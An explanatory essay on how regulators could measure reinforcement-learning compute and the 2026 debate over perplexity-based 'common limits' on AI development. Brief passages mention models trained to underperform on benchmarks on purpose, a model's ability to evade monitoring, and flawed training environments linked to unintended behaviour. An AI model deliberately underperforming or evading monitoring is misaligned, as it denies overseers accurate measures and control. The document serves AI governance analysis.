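The developer can still easily divide the operations by stage when stages overlap, because every pass through a model either generates tokens, scores them, runs a reference model or belongs to an update. The developer needs one counter in the sampling software for every token generated, including those in rollouts that are later abandoned, and another in the training program for the tokens used in training. If the program doesn't replay old rollouts, the difference is the number of discarded tokens. For GPU-hours, the developer can report the chips assigned to each stage and how long those chips sat idle.

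### Checking the figures

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with its parameter-based one, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. They can't set the limit much lower, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

That test is too weak to catch an omitted stage. If the developer of the example run reported all 4,148 GPU-hours but left the judge out of the FLOP count, the reported total would fall from 2.88×10^21 to 1.6×10^21 FLOP, and the implied average utilisation from 19% to 11%. Both utilisation figures are normal for reinforcement learning. In a report divided by stage, the same omission would leave 1,185 GPU-hours with no FLOP count beside them.

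Erben and colleagues also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This type of average stays close to the lower estimate. If the parameter-based estimate came from 6 × N × D, which covers only updates, and the hardware-based one was exactly right, the result for the example run would be

2 × (9.6×10^20) × (2.88×10^21) / (9.6×10^20 + 2.88×10^21) = 1.44×10^21 FLOP

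This is half the correct total. Averaging makes sense when both estimates cover the same work with different errors. When one omits whole stages, the regulator should find out why the estimates differ before combining them.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two sets of figures from the same company can't expose a careful fraud. A regulator could estimate the chip hours independently from energy use, or get records from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but this gives only an upper limit on training, since some of the chips may have been used for other work. Developers can also split a job between suppliers, and some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the owners. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily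 request cloud records as proof of compliance.

Cloud records are probably less informative for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A typical sign of a large training run is tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network. But rollouts don't depend on one another, so a developer can generate them on many smaller clusters, where generating rollouts looks much like serving customers. Telling the two apart would require job records or token logs.

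Employees can reveal what no record shows, for example that a team ran the judge on servers meant for customers and left that compute out of the count. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting channels that would also be open to staff at cloud companies. They also describe a more thorough method, in which chips log their activity for inspectors, but the technology wasn't available when they wrote in 2025.

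### Measuring capability instead

Regulators who care about what a model can do could measure that instead of compute, but Erben and colleagues found several problems with using benchmark scores as thresholds. Scores depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. Developers also can't run a benchmark until the model exists, whereas they can estimate compute before training starts.

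In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the methods used to build modern AI draw on the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. Developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the training loss:

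log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens had a geometric average of one half. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68–0.70. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

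OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a dataset drawn from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the value fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity would not have shown.

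Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token, the second has 0.57, and would seem well past a limit that the first had only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

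Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, summarises them:

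- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model.
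- Companies restricted in pre-training would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these weaknesses. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four that the proposal names, including advances outside pre-training and the difficulty of comparing companies. They think a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development, and they would use it alongside other measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time gained to find better training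 methods.

The third drawback is a good reason to report reinforcement learning compute by stage. If a company stopped at an agreed loss and then used ten times as much compute for sampling, scoring and updates, its perplexity would stay the same, but even the short public table would show the increase. However, a company that doubles its efficiency can build a stronger model without reporting any more compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute alone because much recent progress has come from such efficiency gains.

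Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. Capability tests on the finished model would reflect gains from both reinforcement learning and greater efficiency, but would not show how much compute produced them.
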